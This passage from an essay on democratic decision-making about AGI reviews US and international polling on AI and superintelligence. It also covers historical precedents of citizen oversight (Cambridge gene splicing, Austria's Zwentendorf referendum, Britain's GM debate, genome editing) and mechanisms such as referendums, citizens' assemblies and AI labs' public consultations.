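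Quinnipiac had asked that question before, so its answers are more useful for showing how opinion has changed than for measuring its level at any one time. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The September figure of 53% is practically the same as the March figure, so on this measure opinion became more negative before the summer and then held steady.

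Answers about catastrophe depend just as much on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. Someone who puts the danger at 5% could be somewhat concerned without calling the risk high. The labs' promise of broad benefit has evidently not persuaded most Americans. In the same ABC poll, only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and 13% saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs.

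All these answers are about "AI", which for most people means chatbots, recommendation feeds and tools their employer has just installed. A nurse who finds a chatbot saves her an hour of paperwork will say AI is good for her, but she may have no opinion about a machine that could do her whole job.

### Polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is more directly relevant. The institute surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, and asked when each should be developed. It released the results alongside its own Statement on Superintelligence.

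The headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with the 34% who would make companies wait until it was "proven safe and controllable", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The article's publisher receives money from the institute. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

Campaigners have overstated what these numbers show. thezvi presents the 64% as agreement with the Statement, but the Statement allows superintelligence once two conditions are met. The 30% who said "never" are therefore stricter than the Statement, and the answer the other 34% chose leaves out its second condition, public buy-in. The institute treats the 5% as support for the status quo, but people content with the current pace might not describe it as "as quickly as possible". In the 2026 polls, 14% to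 27% were content with the current pace. Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who didn't pick the fastest option, even the three in ten who didn't pick a ban or a delay either.

The same survey found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and 64% in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI, so at least 37% of the sample endorsed both. Someone might want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the overlap suggests that many people say yes to whatever sounds careful. When Quinnipiac made people choose between stopping and slowing down, only 30% chose stopping.

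Still, other pollsters have got similar results. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Three years earlier, in a YouGov survey of 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, 63% said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Majorities of about six in ten, across different questions and sponsors, are decent evidence that Americans lean against superintelligence.

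Respondents may not hold these views firmly. When the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third offered an opinion. Superintelligence doesn't exist either, and many respondents will have first heard of it from the pollster's description. Their answers are then first reactions to two or three sentences, and might change after a weekend of hearing evidence. But the Future of Life Institute measured how much its respondents understood about AI, and says that those who knew more saw both its advantages and its dangers and wanted tighter safeguards. So ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the caution.

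The survey also found less opposition to expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI as most people use the term, than to superintelligence. It found that 17% would rule out expert-level AI forever, little more than half the share for superintelligence, and 40% wanted a halt until it was controllable and safe. In total, 57% favored one of these restraints, compared with 64% for superintelligence. Citing polls on superintelligence as evidence of views on AGI would therefore overstate the opposition.

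### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of the two groups' views. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States and chose to reply, so they don't represent the whole profession.

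| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will mean fewer truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

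The experts know more about AI, but three-quarters of them expect to gain from it themselves, which probably influences their hopes for everybody else. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those who worked in business.

The public isn't always gloomier than the experts, as the row on truck drivers shows, and the two groups nearly agree on questions of control. Majorities of both worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Deferring to experts would therefore mean overruling the public on whether AI will do good, but not on whether it needs more oversight.

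Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still relied on these 2024 data. The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures, from spring 2026. Its experts were about as hopeful as Pew's, but 42% of its public sample expected a positive effect from AI, 25 points more than in Pew's. Other polls show Americans becoming more negative about AI over that period, so a real rise in optimism is unlikely. The gap may have more to do with how each organisation recruits its public sample.

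### Where the American picture fails

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and are among the people most worried about AI. In the 2024 Ipsos AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, though not China. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Trust in government differed even more, with 89% of Indians trusting their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Americans' concern about AI may partly reflect doubt that their government will regulate it well.

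Ipsos recruits mostly online, so its respondents in China, Indonesia and other middle-income countries are richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Pew's samples are better, but it found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Most of the answers from India and Kenya therefore come from people who know little or nothing about a technology that might take their jobs.

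Neither survey asked whether anyone should build AGI, but a British one came close. In January 2025, YouGov found in a poll for the campaign group ControlAI that 60% of respondents favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans, a share similar to that in America. It is unclear whether Chinese or Indian enthusiasm for AI products would extend to superintelligence. This matters because any worldwide test of public buy-in would depend far more on those two countries than on the United States.

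### Whether people would pay for a slower pace

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. Quinnipiac tried to include a tradeoff by asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. But 77% of the same sample wanted development to slow down or stop anyway, so for most of them a slowdown was not a sacrifice.

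Pollsters have asked better questions about the fear of losing to China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, and 23% thought the reverse. In December 2025, 80% of voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute worded the argument "better us than China" in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. Most Americans care about the rivalry (69% told Quinnipiac that competing with China was important), but they rank it below safety. Most therefore don't share the US government's reason for refusing to slow down, at least while defeat by China remains abstract.

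None of these polls mentioned the downside of delay that matters most in Bostrom's calculation, which is that people will die while they wait for cures. A pollster could ask whether respondents would accept ten more years without a treatment for Alzheimer's disease to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, then vary the numbers to see where people change their minds. Until someone does this, both Häggström's claim that ordinary people would refuse Bostrom's gamble and the opposite view remain guesses.

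People come closest to a choice with consequences when they are asked about building data centres nearby. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community, where it might bring tax revenue and construction work. This opposition could slow the labs, since they can't train larger models without more data centres. But many opponents are thinking of noise and electricity bills, and would presumably object as much to an aluminium smelter.

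### Whom people want in charge

A few polls include a direct question about who should decide. The clearest poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, is based on interviews with 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% named the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation.

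The industry's first place seems odd given the other results. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The industry came first partly because it was a single option, while voters who wanted elected politicians in charge had three options, which together received 61%.

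Many people also distrust politicians on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, as did 49% in the ABC poll. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI. Yet two-thirds in the ABC poll also said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. These views are compatible, since people can want their government to act and still expect it to do the job badly. In CBS News' September poll, people favoured joint management by companies and government, perhaps so that each could keep an eye on the other.

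The Future of Life Institute asked more broadly who should determine the trajectory of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. About half of respondents preferred some kind of scientific body, and far fewer chose the companies. This gives some support to the view that people want experts in charge, though the institute's campaign makes scientific consensus a condition, and its respondents had just answered questions about whether AI was safe. Scientists are a natural choice for judging safety, but fewer people might choose them to decide who should receive the profits.

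None of these polls asked who should decide whether to build AGI at all. Fox asked about overseeing AI, which assumes that somebody builds it, and the institute asked about steering it. Across the two questions, the reported answers include Congress, the states and a committee of scientists, but not the public itself, whether through a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

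## What happened when citizens had a say over earlier technologies?

Pollsters have rarely asked whether the public should decide about AGI, but ordinary people have had a say over other technologies. In 1976 nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could continue splicing genes in the city. Two years later Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station. In 2003 the British government paid for a nationwide debate on genetically modified crops. In 2015 leading scientists said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until society broadly agreed to it.

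### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, for example by putting an animal gene into a bacterium. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers to hold off on two kinds of experiment, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. One would give bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the suspected danger, and to postpone the most hazardous experiments.

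In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the historian Scheffler (2025) points out that the scientists at Asilomar discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's real legacy as this model of scientists governing themselves, which people still hold up as an example.

The public became involved because Harvard wanted a new P3 laboratory, the second-highest of four containment levels. It advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June 1976 a local paper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with Harvard for years. He called hearings, and the first opened with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's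 Law'*. Vellucci wanted to know why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says the moratorium covered only the riskier experiments, at levels P3 and P4, while Scheffler says it halted all recombinant DNA work. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members the city manager chose. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones who disagreed and he doubted he could find any without a settled view.

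The manager chose local people instead, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had been mayor. They were not a cross-section of the city, since he had picked them himself and several knew a good deal about medicine or local politics.

Their task was narrow. They had to say whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge, and they could only advise. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for documents. Acting as a kind of citizens' court, they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", and they put the wider philosophical questions aside as outside their remit. After about four months they recommended that the research continue under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards:

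- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train everyone who worked in the laboratory.
- Its safety committee had to include a member of the community with no ties to the institution.
- Experiments at the P3 level had to use specially weakened bacteria.
- Researchers had to test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They also had to check whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers, and report any unusual illness to the city.

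Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's plan. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited anything more dangerous than the board had approved, set a fine of $200 a day, and allowed the health commissioner to close a laboratory.

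Matthew Meselson and George Wald, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, praised the board in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped Berg draft the 1974 appeal, complained that the city forbade experiments the federal rules allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. By the time city officials inspected it in October 1978, the federal government was about to relax its guidelines, so The Harvard Crimson (1978) questioned whether Harvard had wasted its money.

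The board's verdict looks wise partly because gene splicing never caused the epidemic that people feared. The case is good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute in a few months, but we can't infer from it whether they would notice a danger that most experts had missed.

### Did the rules build an industry?

Cambridge is now one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. A writer in the Observer (2026) gives the 1976 process much of the credit, saying companies settled in the city "precisely because the ground rules were known". The writer recommends the process as a model for AI.

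Scientists from several countries started Biogen, the first company to arrive, in 1978. It spread its laboratories internationally so that no single government's rules could delay it. One founder, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about the Cambridge regulations. Internal papers that Scheffler found show that the company's American advisers wanted Cambridge anyway, because they thought a laboratory had to be close to MIT or Harvard to do well.

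The regulations then made Cambridge more attractive to gene-splicing companies, because neighbouring towns had none and nobody knew how they would respond to a permit application. Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, ran into this problem when it tried to move into an old silversmith's works in Somerville. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up. After a further dispute in Boston, it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

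Biogen told Cambridge that the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance, then helped shape the replacement. The company accepted inspections and fees but successfully opposed a yearly review of its permit, which might have closed a plant that had cost millions. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the council passed the new version in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. In later years, banks that financed laboratories asked for proof of the city's approval, and the industry's lobby urged other towns to copy the Cambridge rules.

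So known rules suited companies better than no rules, at least where the neighbours were likely to object. But this doesn't show that the rules created the industry. Genentech and Cetus, two early Californian companies, looked for towns that would leave them alone, and the San Francisco area became a centre of biotechnology too. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, also points to the supply of talent from the local universities. The case does show that citizens' oversight doesn't always drive an industry away.

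### A finished power station in Austria

Cambridge stepped in before Harvard had built its laboratory, but Austria voted on its nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, after the plant was complete and had all its permits. Work had started in 1971, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* puts the cost at more than 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

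Austria's Social Democratic government, the trade unions and industry all wanted to open the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, but protests had grown since 1975 and drew people from every party. Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *Before the referendum* says that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called the vote because he expected to win it and wanted a public mandate. Voters decided whether a law allowing the plant to operate should take effect, and the result was binding.

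*The year 1978*, published by the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, records that on 5 November 1978, 1,576,839 people voted for the law that would have let the plant open and 1,606,308 voted against it. If 14,735 opponents had voted the other way, the plant would have opened. Turnout was 64%, so the winning side made up about a third of the electorate. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for opening the plant was the money the country would otherwise waste. The result shows that voters can still refuse an expensive project at the last moment.

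Some people were voting on Kreisky rather than on nuclear power. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won the general election six months later with a slightly larger majority.

Parliament banned electricity from nuclear fission that December, according to Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998). Kreisky and the next government still looked into opening the plant, and Haus der Geschichte Österreich says that only the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended these efforts. Chernobyl made the narrow majority look far-sighted. The refusal also had a drawback, because Austria built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away.

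### Britain debates modified crops

"GM Nation?" was a public debate in Britain about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It had many more participants than the Cambridge board but much less power than the Austrian electorate. An official advisory commission proposed the debate, and an independent board ran it for six weeks in the summer of 2003. Malcolm Grant, the board's chairman, says in Open University's *GM* that the government had committed itself to listening and taking account of what it heard, but not to doing what people said.

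Anyone could take part. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that about 20,000 people went to more than 600 meetings and about 36,500 filled in a questionnaire. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, on the campaign site GMWatch, reproduces the main results: 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops in Britain, 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food.

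People who volunteer for public meetings about crops usually have a view already, so the organisers also recruited 77 others to reflect the population. The Open University notes that the organisers left out anyone with much previous involvement in the controversy. The recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and keeping diaries, then met again. They completed the questionnaire at both meetings. At first they were less hostile than the volunteers and more open to possible benefits, but their worries about the risks grew as they learned more.

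The board concluded that people's attitudes harden the more they engage with GM. That may be true, but 77 people are too few to establish it, since even in a random sample of that size a percentage can easily be wrong by ten points. Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, also put the questionnaire's attitude questions to a representative sample of the public and found that the debate's participants were more negative about GM food. The questionnaires alone therefore exaggerated the opposition, but dismissing them as the work of activists would have meant overlooking the growing unease in the recruited groups.

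In March 2004, the government approved a GM maize for cattle feed. Novotny (2004), in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize*, an article for a campaign group, says that ministers did so because field trials had found that the weedkiller used on it harmed wildlife less than the chemicals used on ordinary maize. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, an opposition MP asked why the government had ignored the public, and the minister Elliot Morley replied that the debate had "shaped our response" but had never been a referendum. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had a minor influence on policy.

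Morley was right in a way, since nobody had promised the participants a decision. But ministers settled a narrower question than the one they had asked. Many participants had said that they distrusted the government and the big companies, and counting weeds and insects in a trial could not address that distrust.

Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped it before the end of March, saying the conditions attached to the approval made it uneconomic. Supermarkets were already avoiding GM ingredients because shoppers didn't want them. British fields stayed free of commercial GM crops for many years, but the debate contributed little to that outcome.

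### Waiting for a consensus on edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had chafed at the Cambridge ordinance, chaired the organising committee. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that it would be irresponsible to use the technique in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

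The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions as the committee did, and neither specifies whose agreement would count, how much would be enough, or who would assess it. The committee asked the academies to set up a continuing international forum with patients, disabled people, faith leaders and members of the public, but didn't give it the power to declare that society had agreed.

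In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The committee, again chaired by Baltimore, condemned him in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), citing a weak medical reason, a badly designed study, poor protection of the people involved and a lack of openness. It did not list the absence of public agreement, though it may have meant to include this when it said that the work broke international norms. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

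The committee's requirements for future use also no longer included the consensus condition. Instead, the committee required "attention to societal effects", along with independent oversight, a compelling medical need and a few other conditions. It expected public acceptance to differ between countries. It still opposed clinical trials for the time being but thought scientists should start to define a path towards them.

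Some of the people who had worked on the 2015 text tried to keep the condition. In *Nature* in 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg and others called for a fixed-term moratorium, after which a country could allow a particular use only if it had broad societal consensus at home. This was more workable, since one country can at least hold a vote. In 2020, the international commission convened by the American and British academies asked only for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decided. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee concentrated on practical measures such as research registers and ways to report illicit work. The third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable at that time and public discussion important, but did not require consensus.

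Over eight years, then, the demand for society's agreement weakened into a demand for public discussion. A government can meet the weaker demand and still go ahead when most people object. The original condition was perhaps too strong to last, because nobody could show that it had been met and a determined minority could block it forever. In practice, ordinary law restrains most doctors. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable genome editing and none that expressly permitted it.

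### How far AGI resembles these cases

| | Cambridge, 1976–77 | Austria, 1978 | Britain, 2003 | Genome editing since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Nine residents chosen by the city manager | All voters; 64% turned out | About 20,000 volunteers and 77 recruits | Mostly scientists and ethicists |
| What they could decide | Whether risky research was safe for the city, and on what terms | Whether a power station could open | Nothing; they could express views | Nothing; nobody set up a way to ask the public |
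| Binding force | None until the council made the advice law | Full | None | None, apart from national laws |
| Money already spent | Little at Harvard; MIT had a laboratory | About €1 billion | Years of crop development and trials | Research, but no approved treatment |
| Result | Research continued with safeguards | The plant never opened | The government approved one crop, which its owner dropped | One scientist went ahead; later bodies weakened the condition |

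The two bodies with the clearest effect answered questions about a single place. Cambridge could use its public health powers because the laboratory was inside its borders, and even then a councillor who opposed a ban warned that scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Towns have some leverage over AI companies, whose data centres depend on local permits, electricity and water, much as Biogen depended on sewers and zoning. But a town that turned away a data centre would still feel the effects of a model trained elsewhere. AGI's reach is much closer to that of genome editing. The 2015 committee pointed out that altered genes would not stay within one country, and a model can spread faster than genes do over generations, since a copy can cross the world in minutes.

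Residents of Cambridge could picture bacteria leaking from a wooden sewer, and Austrians a reactor accident. Some dangers of AGI are also accidents that people can picture, though larger. Others, such as a slow fall in wages or in the value of a vote, would involve no single event to fear or prevent. The British debate is the closest precedent for these dangers, and it is discouraging. A government could ask its citizens whether they want AGI, hear that they distrust the companies, and then approve a model because it had passed its safety tests.

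Commercial pressure was weakest in Cambridge in 1976, when hardly anyone was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. The board reported that its members had never had to worry about the universities losing money. Six years later, Biogen asked to expand and promised jobs for an empty part of the city, and no citizen came to object. Vellucci himself privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge. The commercial pressure around AGI today is much closer to that of Cambridge in 1982 than in 1976.

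Zwentendorf shows that voters can resist that kind of pressure, but Austria's refusal was unusually easy to live with. Austria lost only one plant, could get its electricity in other ways, and gave no foreign rival a decisive advantage. British shoppers could also refuse GM food by buying something else, whereas an office worker can't opt out when her employer replaces her with an AI system.

A ban is easiest to check when it covers something large and fixed in place. Anyone could see whether the Zwentendorf nuclear power station was running. He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment needed only a small team, and most of the world learned of it when he chose to announce it. Training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres, so it is closer to the Zwentendorf case, though it is harder to inspect than a power station. If researchers learn to build equally capable systems with far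 less computing power, AGI will become harder to police than embryo editing, because there will be no child whose DNA can later reveal what happened.

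## How could the public decide about AGI?

Austrian voters could keep one power station shut, but no existing electorate includes everyone AGI would affect. Letting the public decide about AGI therefore means adapting a procedure designed for smaller questions. The table compares the four main procedures.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they learn first | Who sets the question | Must anyone obey? |
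|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and legislation | All voters, then their representatives | What campaigns and the media tell them; legislators also hold hearings | Parties and legislators | Yes, within the country |
| Referendum | All voters | What the two campaigns tell them | Parliament, the government, or citizens who collect signatures | Often |
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens or hundreds of people chosen by lot | Days or weeks of evidence | Usually the body that commissions it | Rarely |
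| Company consultation | Users or survey participants | Usually very little | The company | No |

### Input and control

Suppose a lab asks the public whether to train a more powerful model, and two-thirds say no. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, the public has merely given input if the lab may train the model anyway, and has control if the lab must comply. Requiring the lab to explain publicly why it ignored the answer would fall in between.

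*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a scale for judging such arrangements. At level zero, an organisation decides alone. At the lower levels, a public process informs the decision, but the organisation still makes it. At higher levels, the result of the process binds the organisation, and further up the public also chooses which questions to take up.

### Laws and referendums

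Legislation and binding referendums can force a lab to stop, but an election is a poor way to find out what voters want done about AGI. Voters choose between whole programmes, and the winning party can hold the position most voters oppose on every issue. In the example below, party A would pause AGI and party B would continue developing it. Each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues.

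| Share of voters | Agrees on AGI with | Agrees on tax with | Agrees on health care with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |
| 40% | A | A | A | A |

A party can win an election by 60% to 40% even when 60% of voters prefer its opponent's position on every issue, including a pause on AGI. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Campaign money makes the problem worse. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

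A referendum lets people vote on AGI separately from issues such as tax and health care, and in some countries citizens can propose the question themselves. Two years after Britain's debate on GM crops, Swiss campaigners who had collected more than 100,000 signatures won a binding vote for a five-year moratorium on growing them, with about 56% in favour. The Swiss parliament has since extended the moratorium several times. Unlike the Swiss public, participants in the British debate did not set the question and could not enforce the answer.

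Companies can use ballot initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and about 59% of voters approved it. A frontier lab could also write its own law and pay for the campaign. A yes-or-no question also suits AGI poorly, because many people would approve of it only under certain conditions, and those conditions would matter more than the approval itself.

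### What the labs did with the answers

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-documented consultation by a lab, which Saffron Huang and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans used the website Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, shown one at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass, and add their own statements, but they couldn't reply to one another. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

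Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups, and the researchers preferred statements that every group supported. Roughly, the software multiplies the share who agree in each group. If 95% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even if the first group makes up four-fifths of the participants and the lower-ranked statement therefore has 82% support overall. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions that divide people. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, did not make the final list. A statement that nobody should build AGI would probably have been left out too.

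The team rewrote the successful statements as principles and trained a model on them. About half the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's list. The public's list put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model was about as good at language and mathematics as a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and people found it about as helpful and harmless. It also showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, in a test of stereotypes.

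The model the participants changed was experimental, though Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to those behind its Claude 3 models. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, but interviewing more people doesn't give any of them control.

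OpenAI took a different approach. One of its founders, Wojciech Zaremba, asked Audrey Tang how far a broader group of people could settle AI policy by deliberation, according to a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2023 the company's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build and test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The company later surveyed more than 1,000 people about the rules for its models' behaviour and changed some of them in response.

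Both companies' efforts belong near the bottom of the democracy scale because the companies chose the topics and used the public's input only to inform decisions they still made themselves. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* makes the same two criticisms and adds that some of these exercises screened out people who knew nothing about AI. Anthropic's did, even though AGI would affect those people as much as anyone else.

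Seats on OpenAI's board would have given the public more power. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed in Democracy Without Borders that a global citizens' assembly replace the company's appointed directors or sit alongside them. Assembly members with a majority on the board could in principle have refused to train a model. No frontier lab has taken up the idea.

### How a citizens' assembly works

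To form a citizens' assembly, organisers invite thousands of people at random, most of whom don't reply. They then hold a lottery among those who accept to pick a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members usually get paid. They hear and question witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them.

Citizens' assemblies are now common. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites a count of almost 600 by November 2021 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes how 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament in Brussels regularly meet to propose policies. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019.

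The larger a random group is, the more reliably its vote reflects what the public would decide. Suppose 45% of the public would favour building AGI after hearing all the evidence. A random group of 100 would still produce a majority in favour about 13% of the time by chance. With 447 members the chance is under 2%, and with 1,000 it is below one in a thousand. These figures assume that everyone invited takes part. If people who like technology are more likely to accept, a larger group will only reproduce that bias more precisely.

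Taiwan held an assembly of 447 people in 2024 on a much narrower AI problem, fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes of well-known people. Tang, then the minister for digital affairs, explains that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and chose the 447 from those who answered. They met online in 44 rooms of about ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the others in the room. A Taiwanese language model called TAIDE then combined the rooms' proposals into one package. The assembly wanted platforms to verify who was behind an advertisement and to compensate victims if they failed to, and the government to slow down connections to platforms that ignored the rules.

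By Tang's account, 85% of the members agreed with the package and the other 15% said they could live with it. Legislators from several parties supported it, and within a year advertisements of this kind fell by 94%. These figures come from the minister responsible for the policy, and better filters or a shift to other kinds of fraud could explain part of the fall. The case still shows that an assembly can produce rules for powerful foreign companies within months if a government wants to enforce them. But the subject was easy, because hardly anyone outside the fraud business favoured the advertisements.

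A large majority at the end of a discussion may have existed at the start. To measure whether people changed their minds, organisers have to ask the same questions before and after, as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab does. In 2019 the lab's researchers brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend, and support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. The lab also helped Meta run online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and later two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. None of these asked whether anyone should build AGI.

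### A world assembly as a witness

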